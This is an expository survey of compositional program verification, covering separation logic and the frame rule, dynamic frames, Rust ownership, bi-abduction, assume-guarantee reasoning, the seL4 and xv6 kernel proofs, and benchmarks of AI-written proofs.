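A linked list stores each element in a node that also holds the address of the next node. In Reynolds's example, a node occupies two adjacent cells. The cell at i contains a value and the cell at i + 1 contains the next address, or nil at the end of the list. The following program reverses the list that starts at i and leaves the result at j:

```
j := nil
while i ≠ nil do
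    m := [i + 1]
    [i + 1] := j
    j := i
    i := m
```

Each pass takes the first node off the list at i and puts it on the front of the list at j. For a list of 1, 2 and 3, the run looks like this:

| Moment | List at i | List at j |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 1, 2, 3 | empty |
| after pass 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| after pass 2 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| after pass 3 | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Suppose the three nodes are at addresses 10, 20 and 30, and another variable x holds 20. Before the reversal, the list at x is 2, 3. Afterwards it is 2, 1, though the program never mentions x.

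To rule this out, let list(i, s) mean that the piece of heap consists of exactly the nodes of a linked list that starts at i and holds the sequence s. If s is empty, list(i, s) means emp with i = nil. If s is the value a followed by the sequence s′, list(i, s) means i ↦ a, n ∗ list(n, s′) for some address n, where "i ↦ a, n" says that the node's two cells hold a and n.

The loop invariant is list(i, s) ∗ list(j, t), where the reverse of s followed by t is the reverse of the original list. (In the table, this gives 3, 2, 1 in every row.) The proof of one pass, with s again equal to a followed by s′, is:

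```
{ list(i, s) ∗ list(j, t) }             and i ≠ nil
{ i ↦ a, n ∗ list(n, s′) ∗ list(j, t) }
m := [i + 1]
{ i ↦ a, m ∗ list(m, s′) ∗ list(j, t) }
[i + 1] := j
{ i ↦ a, j ∗ list(m, s′) ∗ list(j, t) }
{ list(m, s′) ∗ list(i, a followed by t) }
j := i
i := m
{ list(i, s′) ∗ list(j, a followed by t) }
```

The write to [i + 1] changes one cell, and the frame rule carries over the assertions about the remaining cells, including both lists. The next step joins the node at i to the list at j, which is valid because ∗ guarantees that the node is not already in that list. If it were, the write would have made a cycle.

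When the loop ends, i is nil, so s is empty and t is the reversed list. If REV is the whole program and s0 is the original sequence, the result is

{list(i, s0)} REV {list(j, reverse of s0)}.

Now suppose a caller has a second list at x, holding the sequence u. REV assigns only to i, j and m, so one use of the frame rule gives

{list(i, s0) ∗ list(x, u)} REV {list(j, reverse of s0) ∗ list(x, u)}.

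The case in which x is 20 does not satisfy this precondition, because the node at 20 would have to be in both lists.

With an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, the invariant must also state that no address except nil is reachable from both i and j, where reachable means that following some number of next-links leads there. The second list, at x, also requires that no address except nil is reachable both from x and from either i or j. Each pass changes a link, so the prover has to show again that all these conditions hold, even though the program never touches the list at x.

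The number of conditions grows quickly, since ten lists that must not overlap form 45 pairs. More importantly, the conditions about x are part of the loop invariant in the proof of REV, so a caller with a different set of lists needs a new proof. The version with ∗ does not mention x until the last step.

### Modifies clauses and dynamic frames

Kassios (2006), in *Dynamic Frames*, explains why a contract has a `modifies` clause, like the one for `Sort`, instead of a list of everything that stays the same. A programmer cannot write such a list, because later callers will have variables that don't exist yet.

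A `modifies` clause can be misleading when a module hides its data. In Kassios's example, a module gives its callers a set S of whole numbers and stores the elements in a private array L. The contract for inserting an element lists only S as modified, which also covers L because S depends on it. A caller has a value y that is always the first element of the array the pointer p points to, which happens to be L. If L is 7, 3 and the module inserts 5 at the front, y changes from 7 to 5. But the caller's proof treats y as unchanged, because nothing in the contracts connects y with S.

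Earlier solutions restricted how programs could share memory, which excluded some useful designs. Kassios instead let contracts refer to the memory itself, using dynamic frames. A dynamic frame is a set of memory locations, and the set can change as the program runs. A set f frames a value if the value stays the same as long as no location in f changes. If g frames y, and f and g have no location in common, then code that changes only locations in f leaves y unchanged.

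The two sets must also stay disjoint, so Kassios requires f to grow only by newly allocated memory, which cannot already belong to g. Whoever writes the insertion procedure can prove that it meets this requirement without knowing that g exists.

Dafny works similarly, and its `modifies` clauses can name sets of objects. If a program sorts an array `a` and then relies on an earlier fact about an array `b`, Dafny accepts the proof only if it can show that `a` and `b` are different arrays.

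Dynamic frames can describe overlapping structures as directly as separate ones, but the specification has to state the disjointness conditions that ∗ builds in. They also use ordinary logical formulas. *Region logic*, a related system with explicit footprints, uses standard Hoare logic and classical assertions, and *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II* (2013) lists region logic's suitability for SMT solvers as an advantage.

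### Ownership and Rust

O'Hearn describes another way to read the assertions of separation logic, as rights to use memory. The assertion x ↦ − means that the code at this point owns the cell at x, so it may access that cell. The assertion emp means that the code owns nothing, though other parts of the program may be using memory. Allocating a cell creates a right, freeing the cell ends it, and a procedure can pass a right to another part of the program. This reading came out of work on concurrent separation logic, which extends separation logic to programs whose parts run at the same time.

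The programming language Rust builds a similar discipline into its types. Every value has one owner at a time, and assigning the value to another variable usually transfers ownership, after which the compiler rejects uses of the old variable. A program can also lend a value by creating references to it. While references are in use, there may be either one that can write or any number that can only read. This version of the counterexample does not compile:

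```
let mut c = 3;
let y = &c;
let x = &mut c;
*x = 4;
println!("{}", y);
```

Here y is a reading reference to c and x is a writing one. The last line still uses y, so the compiler rejects the line that creates x. Some versions of separation logic have a counterpart to Rust's reading references. They divide the right to a cell into fractions. Several parts of a program can each hold a fraction and read the cell, but only a part that holds the whole right can write to it. O'Hearn notes that researchers have used Iris, a modern form of separation logic, to provide a foundation for Rust's type system.

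A Rust programmer gets these guarantees from the compiler without writing a contract, but they cover less. The type of a reversal procedure can guarantee that it leaves a second list alone, but not that it reverses the first. Some structures also don't fit the rules, such as a doubly linked list, where two neighbours can point to the same node and neither is its obvious single owner. Programmers then use library types that check access at run time, or write code marked `unsafe`, where they are responsible for some of the checks.

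### Inferring contracts by bi-abduction

The frame rule keeps contracts small, but someone still has to write them. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2011), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe their frustration with an earlier tool, SpaceInvader. It could check pointer use automatically, but they first had to study a program for days or weeks to write preconditions. They solved this by having the tool infer the preconditions from its own failed proofs.

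Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce, means inferring a hypothesis that would explain something. Here the hypothesis is a piece of memory. Let A describe the memory available at some point in the proof, and let B be the precondition of the next instruction or call. Bi-abduction finds M and F such that

A ∗ M implies B ∗ F.

M is the missing memory, which the code needs and the proof does not yet have. F is the frame, the part of the available memory that the next step does not need. In O'Hearn's example, the tool starts with emp and works through `[x] := y` and `[y] := x`:

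| Instruction | Available (A) | Needed (B) | Missing (M) | Left over (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [x] := y | emp | x ↦ − | x ↦ − | emp |
| [y] := x | x ↦ y | y ↦ − | y ↦ − | x ↦ y |

Each missing piece becomes part of the precondition for the whole sequence. The frame rule carries the left-over piece past the instruction. The result is

{x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ −} [x] := y; [y] := x {x ↦ y ∗ y ↦ x}.

This precondition is sufficient but not the weakest possible. The code would also run safely if x and y were equal, and the cell would then contain its own address.

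Calls work the same way. Calcagno and colleagues take a procedure p(y) that allocates a one-element list at x and then calls foo(x, y). The contract of foo requires list(x) ∗ list(y) and guarantees list(x), where list(x) now means any list that starts at x. At the call, the tool has only the list at x, so the missing list(y) becomes the precondition of p. The procedure p returns a list.

The answer M = B doesn't work here, because the memory at x would then appear in both A and M, and no state satisfies that. The contract would have an always-false precondition, like the faulty version of `Abs`. The tool therefore looks for a missing piece M that is consistent with A and, ideally, no larger than necessary.

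Loops are harder because a loop that walks along a list needs one more cell on every pass, so the tool has to generalise from a few cells to a list of any length. This generalisation is a guess, so Calcagno and colleagues then run a separate forward analysis from each inferred precondition, which generates the postcondition and discards preconditions that turn out to be wrong. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025) is a recent attempt to handle loops better.

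The tool can first analyse procedures that call no others, then use their contracts to analyse the procedures that call them. It can analyse a procedure without its callers, so it also works on incomplete programs. If a programmer changes a procedure, the tool can keep its stored results for procedures that do not depend on the changed one. It can fail on one procedure and still succeed on others, and in the larger trials it could prove nothing about some procedures. The inferred contracts concern the safe use of memory, such as not following an invalid pointer, and would not establish that a sorting procedure sorts. The industrial analyser Infer grew out of this method.

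### Shared structures and properties of the whole heap

The frame rule needs the memory to divide into separate parts, but some data structures have parts that overlap on purpose, often to save space. Reynolds gives the example of a procedure that copies a tree by copying its left subtree, then its right subtree, and then joining the two copies. The procedure still works when the subtrees share nodes, but the proof fails.

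Suppose i1 points to the structure ((3, 4), (5, 6)), and i2 points to the (5, 6) node inside it. A natural contract for copying requires that the original still represent the same value afterwards and that the copy be a separate tree. A procedure could meet this contract for i1 and still swap the contents of the two inner nodes, as long as it also swapped the pointers to them. The structure at i1 would still be ((3, 4), (5, 6)), but i2 would now point to (3, 4).

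The real procedure only reads its input, but its contract does not say so, and the frame rule cannot supply this fact because the memory at i2 is not separate from the memory at i1. Reynolds strengthens the contract with a variable p that stands for any assertion about the heap. If p holds before the call, it must hold afterwards of the memory apart from the new copy. The contract must therefore explicitly state what the frame rule would otherwise have provided.

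Researchers have proved harder cases with the separating implication, P −∗ Q. A heap satisfies it if adding any separate piece of memory that satisfies P produces a heap that satisfies Q, so it can describe a structure with a piece missing. Yang used it in a proof of the Schorr–Waite algorithm, which marks the nodes of a graph by reversing its pointers during the search and restoring them later. Hobor and Villard used it for programs with substantial sharing, including the copying algorithm of a garbage collector. These proofs require more than unrolling a definition and applying the frame rule, and Chu and Jaffar, in *Local Reasoning on Recursive Data Structures*, still judge that separation logic does not easily accommodate shared or cyclic structures. Regular cycles, however, such as the pair of cells that point to each other, are not a problem.

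Other properties concern the whole heap at once. Suppose that the list has nodes at 10, 20 and 30, and that every cell in use is reachable from i. The instruction `[11] := nil` changes one cell, and by the frame rule all the others keep their contents. But the nodes at 20 and 30, which occupy four of those unchanged cells, are no longer reachable. Reachability cannot be the R of the frame rule, because it depends on the cell at 11 as well as on the rest.

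A limit on total memory causes a similar problem. A thousand procedures may each allocate a cell and meet their contracts, yet together use more memory than the machine has. The axiom for allocation above assumes that allocation always succeeds. Infer's rule for C's allocation function instead allows for failure. Its postcondition is that x either points to a new cell or is 0, so the caller has to handle both cases. To prove that allocation never fails, a programmer would also have to state in each contract how much memory the procedure may use.

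## Assume-guarantee rules for parts that run together

A contract describes only the start and end of a call. Suppose a bank account holds 100, and one process adds 10 to it while another adds 20. Each process reads the balance, adds its amount and writes the result back. Run alone, each meets the contract that the new balance is the old one plus its amount. If one runs after the other, the final balance is 130. But if both read 100 before either writes, the final balance is 110 or 120, depending on which process writes last. This error arises between the start and end of the calls, which the contracts do not cover. The frame rule does not help either, because both processes need the same memory cell and ∗ requires them to use separate memory.

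Many programs that run together, such as database servers, are meant to keep running until someone switches them off. Every Hoare triple is true of code that never finishes, so a specification for such a program has to cover the whole run, including what the program's environment may do during it. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input line. If a line carries a voltage halfway between the two, the circuit will not produce a proper output, so its specification must rule out such inputs.

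### The non-circular rule

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. Here A and P are statements about entire runs. M1 ∥ M2 stands for two components running together, and "true" is the assumption that asks nothing of the surroundings. The simplest rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩.

Păsăreanu's *Automated Compositional Verification* uses two small machines, Input and Output. Input repeatedly takes an item (in), passes it on (send) and waits for an acknowledgement (ack). Output repeatedly receives the item (send), delivers it (out) and acknowledges it (ack). The machines can perform send and ack only together. The property P, called Order, is that in and out alternate, beginning with in.

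Let A be the statement that out happens exactly once between each send and the next ack, and at no other time. The proof has three steps:

1. Input satisfies Order if its surroundings satisfy A. After taking an item, Input sends it and waits for the ack. By A, exactly one out happens before that ack, so one out separates each in from the next.
2. Output satisfies A whatever its surroundings do, because it always goes through send, out and ack in that order.
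3. Every run of the two machines together is a run in which Output takes part, so it satisfies A. Input is therefore in a system that satisfies A, and Order holds.

This reasoning is not circular, because the proof about Output assumes nothing about Input. The same rule applies to consecutive layers of a neural network, where a guarantee about one layer's outputs becomes the assumption about the next layer's inputs.

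The rule saves work if A is much simpler than M2. Two machines with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states. If a machine with ten states can express A, checking each premise involves about 10,000 combinations, not counting the states that track P.

### The circular rule

Often neither proof can come first, because each component works properly only if the other does. One would then like to use this rule:

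If M1 guarantees G1 assuming G2, and M2 guarantees G2 assuming G1, then M1 ∥ M2 guarantees both.

In ordinary logic this is a fallacy. "If G2 then G1" and "if G1 then G2" are both true when G1 and G2 are both false. Whether the rule works for programs depends on the kind of guarantee, as Abadi and Lamport show with two processes that copy each other's variable:

```
Process C:  c starts at 0;  repeat forever:  c := d
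Process D:  d starts at 0;  repeat forever:  d := c
```

First let G1 be "c is always 0" and G2 be "d is always 0". C guarantees G1 assuming G2, D guarantees G2 assuming G1, and the conclusion that both variables stay 0 follows by induction on steps:

1. At the start, both variables are 0.
2. Suppose both have been 0 in the first n states of the run.
3. C has then had only zeros to copy, so c is still 0 in the next state. The same goes for D and d.
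4. So both are 0 in the first n + 1 states, and the argument repeats without end.

Step 3 needs a strict reading of "C guarantees G1 assuming G2". In Abadi and Lamport's definition, if G2 holds for the first n states, G1 must hold for the first n + 1, and if G2 holds throughout, so must G1. A plain "if G2 then G1" would be too weak. It would accept a run in which both variables jump to 1 at the fifth step, since both assumptions are false in that run.

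Now let G1 be "c eventually becomes 1" and G2 be "d eventually becomes 1". C still guarantees G1 assuming G2, since if d becomes 1 and stays there, C will copy it. D guarantees G2 assuming G1 for the same reason. But both variables start at 0 and each is only ever set to the other's value, so they stay 0 forever and the conclusion is false.

The induction does not work here because there is no particular step at which C violates its guarantee. However long c has been 0, it could still become 1 at the next step. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". A safety property is one that a run can violate only at a definite moment, such as "c is always 0". A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as "c eventually becomes 1".

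The theorem in *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the failing premise explicit. It uses the closure of a guarantee, the strongest safety property that the guarantee implies. The closure of "c is always 0" is the statement itself, while the closure of "c eventually becomes 1" is "true", because any finite beginning of a run can be extended to one where c becomes 1. For two components with no outside environment, the theorem's two main premises are that the closures of the guarantees together imply each component's assumption, and that the guarantees themselves together imply the property wanted of the whole.

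| | Both stay 0 | Both eventually become 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the two guarantees | c is always 0; d is always 0 | true; true |
| Do the closures imply the assumptions? | yes | no |
| Do the guarantees imply the property of the whole? | yes | yes |

Proving a liveness property requires breaking the circular dependence between assumptions and guarantees. If we replace D with a process that sets d to 1 without reading c, its guarantee needs no assumption, and the non-circular rule proves that c eventually becomes 1. Abadi and Lamport write each assumption as a safety property and put any reliance on progress in the guarantee, as in "if the surroundings keep responding, this component keeps making progress".

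Circular safety arguments are also useful for less trivial programs. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two processes compute a greatest common divisor. One subtracts b from a whenever a > b, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b > a. Starting from a = 12 and b = 8, a becomes 4, then b becomes 4, which is the answer. In a more detailed version, the first process copies b into a private variable and subtracts the copy a moment later. If b changed from 8 to 5 in between, the process would subtract the outdated 8. So the proof that the detailed version behaves like the simple one has to assume that b does not change while a > b. The other process guarantees this because it changes b only when b > a, and its own proof needs the matching guarantee about a. Both guarantees are safety properties, so the circular argument is sound.

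Small changes to a circular rule can make it unsound. Păsăreanu gives an unsound rule with the premises ⟨A1⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨A2⟩ M2 ⟨P⟩, and the requirement that P implies both A1 and A2. If A1 and A2 are both P itself, the premises require only that runs satisfying P satisfy P, so every pair of machines satisfies them. The rule becomes sound if P must hold at the start and then one step longer than each assumption. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, lists circular properties among the pitfalls for hardware engineers who use commercial model checkers, tools that search all the states a design can reach.

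A sound rule may also be unable to prove some true properties. Namjoshi and Trefler show in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* that several circular rules have this weakness, and they present one that is sound and complete.

### What a proof may assume about other processes

The bank account example shows how much we can assume in a proof with the main methods. From here on, we treat each addition as a single indivisible step.

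Susan Owicki and David Gries published their method in 1976. The prover writes assertions before and after each step of a process, and may rely on them only after checking that no step of another process can make them false. They called this condition interference freedom. For the account, the assertions are:

| Process | Balance before its addition | Balance after its addition |
|---|---|---|
| adds 10 | 100 or 120 | 110 or 130 |
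| adds 20 | 100 or 110 | 120 or 130 |

When both processes have finished, both assertions in the last column hold, and only 130 satisfies both. One of the four checks is that adding 20 cannot break "100 or 120". That addition happens only when the balance is 100 or 110, so if the assertion is true beforehand, the balance is 100 and becomes 120. If the additions could be interrupted, the second process could read 100, wait until the first had finished, and write 120, which breaks "110 or 130".

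These checks need the code and assertions of every process, so the method does not give each process a proof of its own. For example, if a third process adds 40, the balance before the first addition could be 100, 120, 140 or 160, and the prover has to revise the other assertions as well.

Cliff Jones removed this dependence in the early 1980s with rely-guarantee reasoning. Each process's specification gains a rely condition, which limits the changes other processes may make, and a guarantee condition, which limits the changes the process itself makes. Each guarantee must imply the rely conditions of the other processes. In the example, both conditions can be "the balance never goes down". The process that adds 10 then ends with a balance of at least 110, and the one that adds 20 with at least 120. Both proofs still hold if a third process adds 40. The result is less precise, however, because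 the proof now shows only that the first two processes leave at least 120, when they actually leave 130. Proving the exact total requires extra variables that record which processes have already made their additions.

Rely-guarantee reasoning is circular, but it is sound for the same reason as the argument that c and d stay 0. A rely condition concerns individual steps, so if it were ever broken, some step would be the first to break it, and every process would have kept its guarantee until then.

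Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy (1981) studied processes that send messages instead of sharing variables. In their method, a proof may assume something about the messages so far, such as that every number received was positive. Abadi and Lamport describe Misra and Chandy's theorem as the first they know of that allowed circular assumptions for safety properties. Amir Pnueli was the first to write assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", so a proof can also assume that the surroundings will make progress. His circular theorem covered safety but did not extend to liveness (progress) properties, for which he used plain implication.

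Concurrent separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn proposed in 2004, allows a proof to assume that no other process touches the memory that its own process owns. The rule for running two pieces of code together is:

If {P1} C1 {Q1} and {P2} C2 {Q2}, then {P1 ∗ P2} C1 ∥ C2 {Q1 ∗ Q2}, provided that neither piece changes a variable that the other uses.

Two copies of the list-reversal program, each with its own variables, can therefore reverse two separate lists at the same time. The existing proof covers both copies without any interference checks, because ∗ rules out interference.

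Shared memory such as the account needs a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. The prover chooses an invariant for the memory that the lock protects, for example that the balance is at least 100. A process that takes the lock gains ownership of that memory and may assume the invariant. It may break the invariant but must restore it before releasing the lock. When a process does not hold the lock, its proof may assume nothing about the current balance.

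### Learning the assumption

In the proof about Input and Output, a person had to invent the assumption A. In 2003, Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu showed how a program can find A when the components have finitely many states. They used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others. L* uses queries about whether the unknown automaton accepts particular sequences, and periodically proposes a candidate automaton. Here a model checker answers the queries.

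Păsăreanu runs the method on Input and Output. The assumption can mention only send, out and ack, the actions of Output. For each sequence, the model checker determines whether Input keeps to Order when its surroundings perform exactly that sequence:

| Sequence | Order kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | Input takes one item and can go no further |
| out | no | out happens before any in |
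| ack | yes | Input is not yet ready for an ack, so nothing goes wrong |
| send | yes | Input takes an item and sends it |

L* uses these answers, and those for three longer sequences that begin with out, to build its first candidate, which allows send and ack at any time and never allows out. The model checker tests the first premise, that Input satisfies Order under this assumption, and finds a counterexample: in, send, ack, in. Input takes two items with no delivery in between. The candidate is too permissive, so L* learns that it must reject the sequence send, ack.

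After more queries, L* proposes a candidate with two states:

| State | send | out | ack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready (start) | go to "sent" | forbidden | stay |
| sent | go to "ready" | go to "ready" | forbidden |

The first premise now holds, because after a send, Input cannot receive its ack until an out has happened. The second premise also holds, because Output's cycle of send, out, ack passes through the states sent, ready and ready. Together, the two premises prove Order. The candidate also accepts two sends in a row, but this is harmless because Input never sends twice without an ack.

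If the second premise fails, the model checker returns a sequence of Output's actions that the candidate forbids. The tool then tests whether Input violates Order on that sequence. If it does, the whole system violates Order. If not, the candidate was too strict, and L* loosens it. Each new candidate has more states than the last, and the process stops no later than when it reaches the weakest assumption, which restricts M1's surroundings no more than M1 needs.

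An assumption learned from a design model can also be reused to check the code. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh used simplified models of the control software for an experimental Mars rover to find and correct a violation of a safety property. They then learned an assumption from the models and used it to check the Java code. Calls inserted into the program send each relevant event to two small automata, one for the assumption and one for the property. If an event breaks the assumption, the model checker abandons that run, because the real surroundings would never produce it. If an event breaks the property, the checker reports an error. The check showed that the code preserved the property.

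The savings were uneven. In a related study of the rover's resource arbiter, which decides which program may use an instrument, Păsăreanu reports that checking by parts worked for more than five user programs, while checking the whole system ran out of memory. She also reports that learning can take much more time and is not always better than checking the whole system, though it sometimes needs far less memory. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2006), Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke examined how to split a system and found that splitting it and generating the assumption automatically often saved little.

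One reason is that the rule helps only when a small assumption exists, and the way programmers find it convenient to divide a system may not allow one. Giannakopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that a system's architecture is not always the best decomposition for verification. An alternative to learning starts from a coarse summary of M2, so that the second premise holds automatically, and adds detail until the first premise holds too. In Păsăreanu's comparison, this method ran faster than the improved version of the learning method in only 6 of 15 cases, and she names unbalanced splits as a problem.

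### Local invariants for protocols of any size

These learning methods need finitely many states, but designers want a protocol for several servers to work for any number of them. The usual proof of such a protocol relies on an inductive invariant, a formula that, like a loop invariant, is true at the start and stays true after every step. Tools can sometimes find one by searching. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) says these formulas become complicated mainly because every step of the whole system has to preserve them. Its method looks for a smaller invariant for each component, which only that component's steps have to preserve under the component's assumption.

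Their running example is a simple version of two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several databases either all commit a transaction or all abort it. Each database reports when it is prepared. A coordinator tells the databases to commit if all are prepared, and to abort otherwise. A database that has not yet reported may also abort by itself. The property to prove is that no database aborts while another commits.

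Dardik and Kang connect the components with what they call a bridge formula, which is the assumption A of the non-circular rule. It requires that if any database has received a commit, all have reported that they are prepared, and that if any has received an abort, none has received a commit. The formula refers to past events because the components share events but no variables.

The coordinator guarantees the bridge formula with no assumption. Given the formula, the databases satisfy the property. Suppose one database committed and another aborted. Because the first committed, the second must have reported that it was prepared. After that it could not abort by itself, so it must have received an abort. Then no database received a commit, which contradicts the first database's commit. Dardik and Kang prove that joining the local invariants with "and" always gives an inductive invariant for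 the whole system, including the extra variables that record past events.

They tested the method on two protocols, using an existing search tool, Endive, for both the whole system and the parts. In the full version of two-phase commit, the network may delay, lose or reorder messages, so it becomes a third component between the coordinator and the databases. Endive took 34.82 seconds to find an invariant for the whole system, 30.43 seconds for the network component and 15.44 seconds for the databases. The method is faster only if the searches run in parallel, which saves about 13% of the time.

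The other protocol, which MongoDB uses, keeps copies of a log of requests consistent across servers. In each numbered term, the servers elect a leader that accepts new requests. Endive could not find an invariant for the whole protocol. After the split into three components, it found one for the smallest in 19.80 seconds and failed on the other two, so Dardik and Kang wrote those invariants by hand. They had also written an invariant for the whole protocol by hand. Its machine-checked proof took 1,686 steps, compared with 372 in total for the three local proofs (61, 123 and 188).

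One part of the bridge formula is that each term has at most one leader. The election component guarantees this and the log component assumes it, so a designer could change the election method without changing the proof about the log if the new method gives the same guarantee. However, Dardik and Kang chose the components and wrote the bridge formulas by hand for both protocols, and they leave automating both tasks to future work.

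## How far proof by parts has scaled, and what it costs

Proving a program in parts should reduce the number of paths to check from the product of the parts' path counts to their sum. Records from finished proofs of whole systems show how much of that saving is achieved in practice. They give the size of the code, the size of the proof and the time each stage took.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel is the code that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps the kernel small by leaving jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof, written in the interactive proof assistant Isabelle, that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification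 requires.

They divided the proof in two ways. The first follows function boundaries, with a precondition and a postcondition for each function. The second uses three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification (4,900 lines) describes the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel, without describing how the kernel does it.
- The executable specification (13,000 lines) adds the data structures and algorithms.
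- The third description is the C code itself.

A detailed description refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows everything the detailed one can do. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The executable specification has the same role as the middle assertion in Hoare's rule of composition. If the C code changes but still refines the executable specification, the proof relating the two specifications still holds.

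| Stage | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Executable specification refines abstract | 110,000 | 8 |
| C code refines executable specification | 55,000 | under 3 |
| Tools, libraries and language framework | most of the rest | 9 |

The whole seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code, so it has about 27 lines for each line verified. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only 6 person-years, because the tools would already exist.

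### Invariants about the whole kernel

Most of the work specific to seL4 went into invariants that every kernel operation has to preserve, so it was not local to any function. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of these invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage, or about 6.4 of the 11 person-years they spent on seL4 itself.

Some invariants describe a single data structure. For example, the kernel keeps threads that are waiting to run in a doubly linked list, and each backward link must point to the previous node. Any function that writes through a pointer might break a link by accident, so the proof has to rule this out for the whole kernel. Separation logic would help, since its frame rule shows that code which doesn't own the list leaves it unchanged.

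Other invariants connect objects that may be far apart in memory. A program needs a capability, a kind of token, to use one of the kernel's objects. When the kernel wants to reuse a region of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the old objects there. It makes only a quick test, which is whether the capability for the region has any children in a tree that records how capabilities derive from one another. If there are none, reuse is safe, for these reasons:

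1. Any capability to an object in the region would be a descendant of the region's capability, so no such capability exists.
2. Any object that contains references to others has a capability to it somewhere, so the objects in the region contain no references.
3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first. The objects in the region contain none, so nothing refers to them.

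The code compares pointers in one place, but each of the three steps relies on a fact about the entire kernel. A new function may have to preserve all 150 invariants, and a new invariant must be checked against every function. The number of checks can therefore grow with the number of functions times the number of invariants, although Isabelle handles many of the simpler checks automatically. This is much slower growth than multiplying paths would cause, but faster than growth in proportion to the size of the code.

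Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel to keep the proof manageable. The verified version runs on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, so the proof rarely has to deal with code that pauses partway through. During such a pause, any other activity in the kernel might run. The code would have to establish the preconditions of all those activities before pausing, and each of them would have to restore what the code needs to continue.

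The proof found mistakes that testing had missed. Before the second stage began, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The second stage uncovered 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Later changes to low-level code took little effort to verify again if they didn't affect the kernel's observable behaviour.

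### What the proofs assume

In 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. These assumptions play the role of A in the non-circular rule, but nobody had proved the second premise, that the surroundings satisfy them. The group has since reduced the number of assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* notes that the proof now extends to binary code, high-level security properties and several hardware platforms. The developers still test the kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

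Another way to remove the compiler from the list is to prove it correct. A compiler translates a program through a series of forms, and if every translation preserves the program's meaning, the whole series does too. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with such a proof. Researchers have tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and the seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes their findings. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong output code, after about six years of processor time. It had none of the bugs they had found in the middle part of every other compiler.

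### A kernel proof written with AI agents

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision. Its proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step, so nobody needs to read them.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
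|---|---|---|
| Lines of code verified | 7,500 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | about 27 | about 240 |
| Time on the proof, including tools | 20 person-years | 102 days |

The ratios are not directly comparable. The xv6 proof also covers some user programs, and it starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the processor, so it includes the start-up and assembly code that the 2009 proof assumed correct. It also accounts for several processor cores running at once and for power failures at any moment. Still, two researchers completed a proof eight times as long in less than four months. The agents wrote the tedious parts, while the researchers planned the proof and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

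Although proofs had become easier to write, checking every possible interleaving was still impractical, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, which let each proof deal with one function, one core or one device at a time. They extended ownership from memory to the processor's registers. xv6 had not been designed for verification, but they changed little in it apart from fixing 11 bugs. They also found a bug in the published model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct.

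Their main theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it too. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond.

### Scores on single functions

Benchmarks measure AI-written proofs on many small tasks instead of one large system. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) deleted the loop invariants and assertions from more than 750 verified Dafny programs and asked models to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the programs. The best model succeeded on 68% of the programs. The programs average about 53 lines, according to *DafnyPro* (2026).

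Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, repeated the test a year later, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%. Their headline figure of 96% counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it. They also set a harder task, which they call vericoding, where the model receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
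|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

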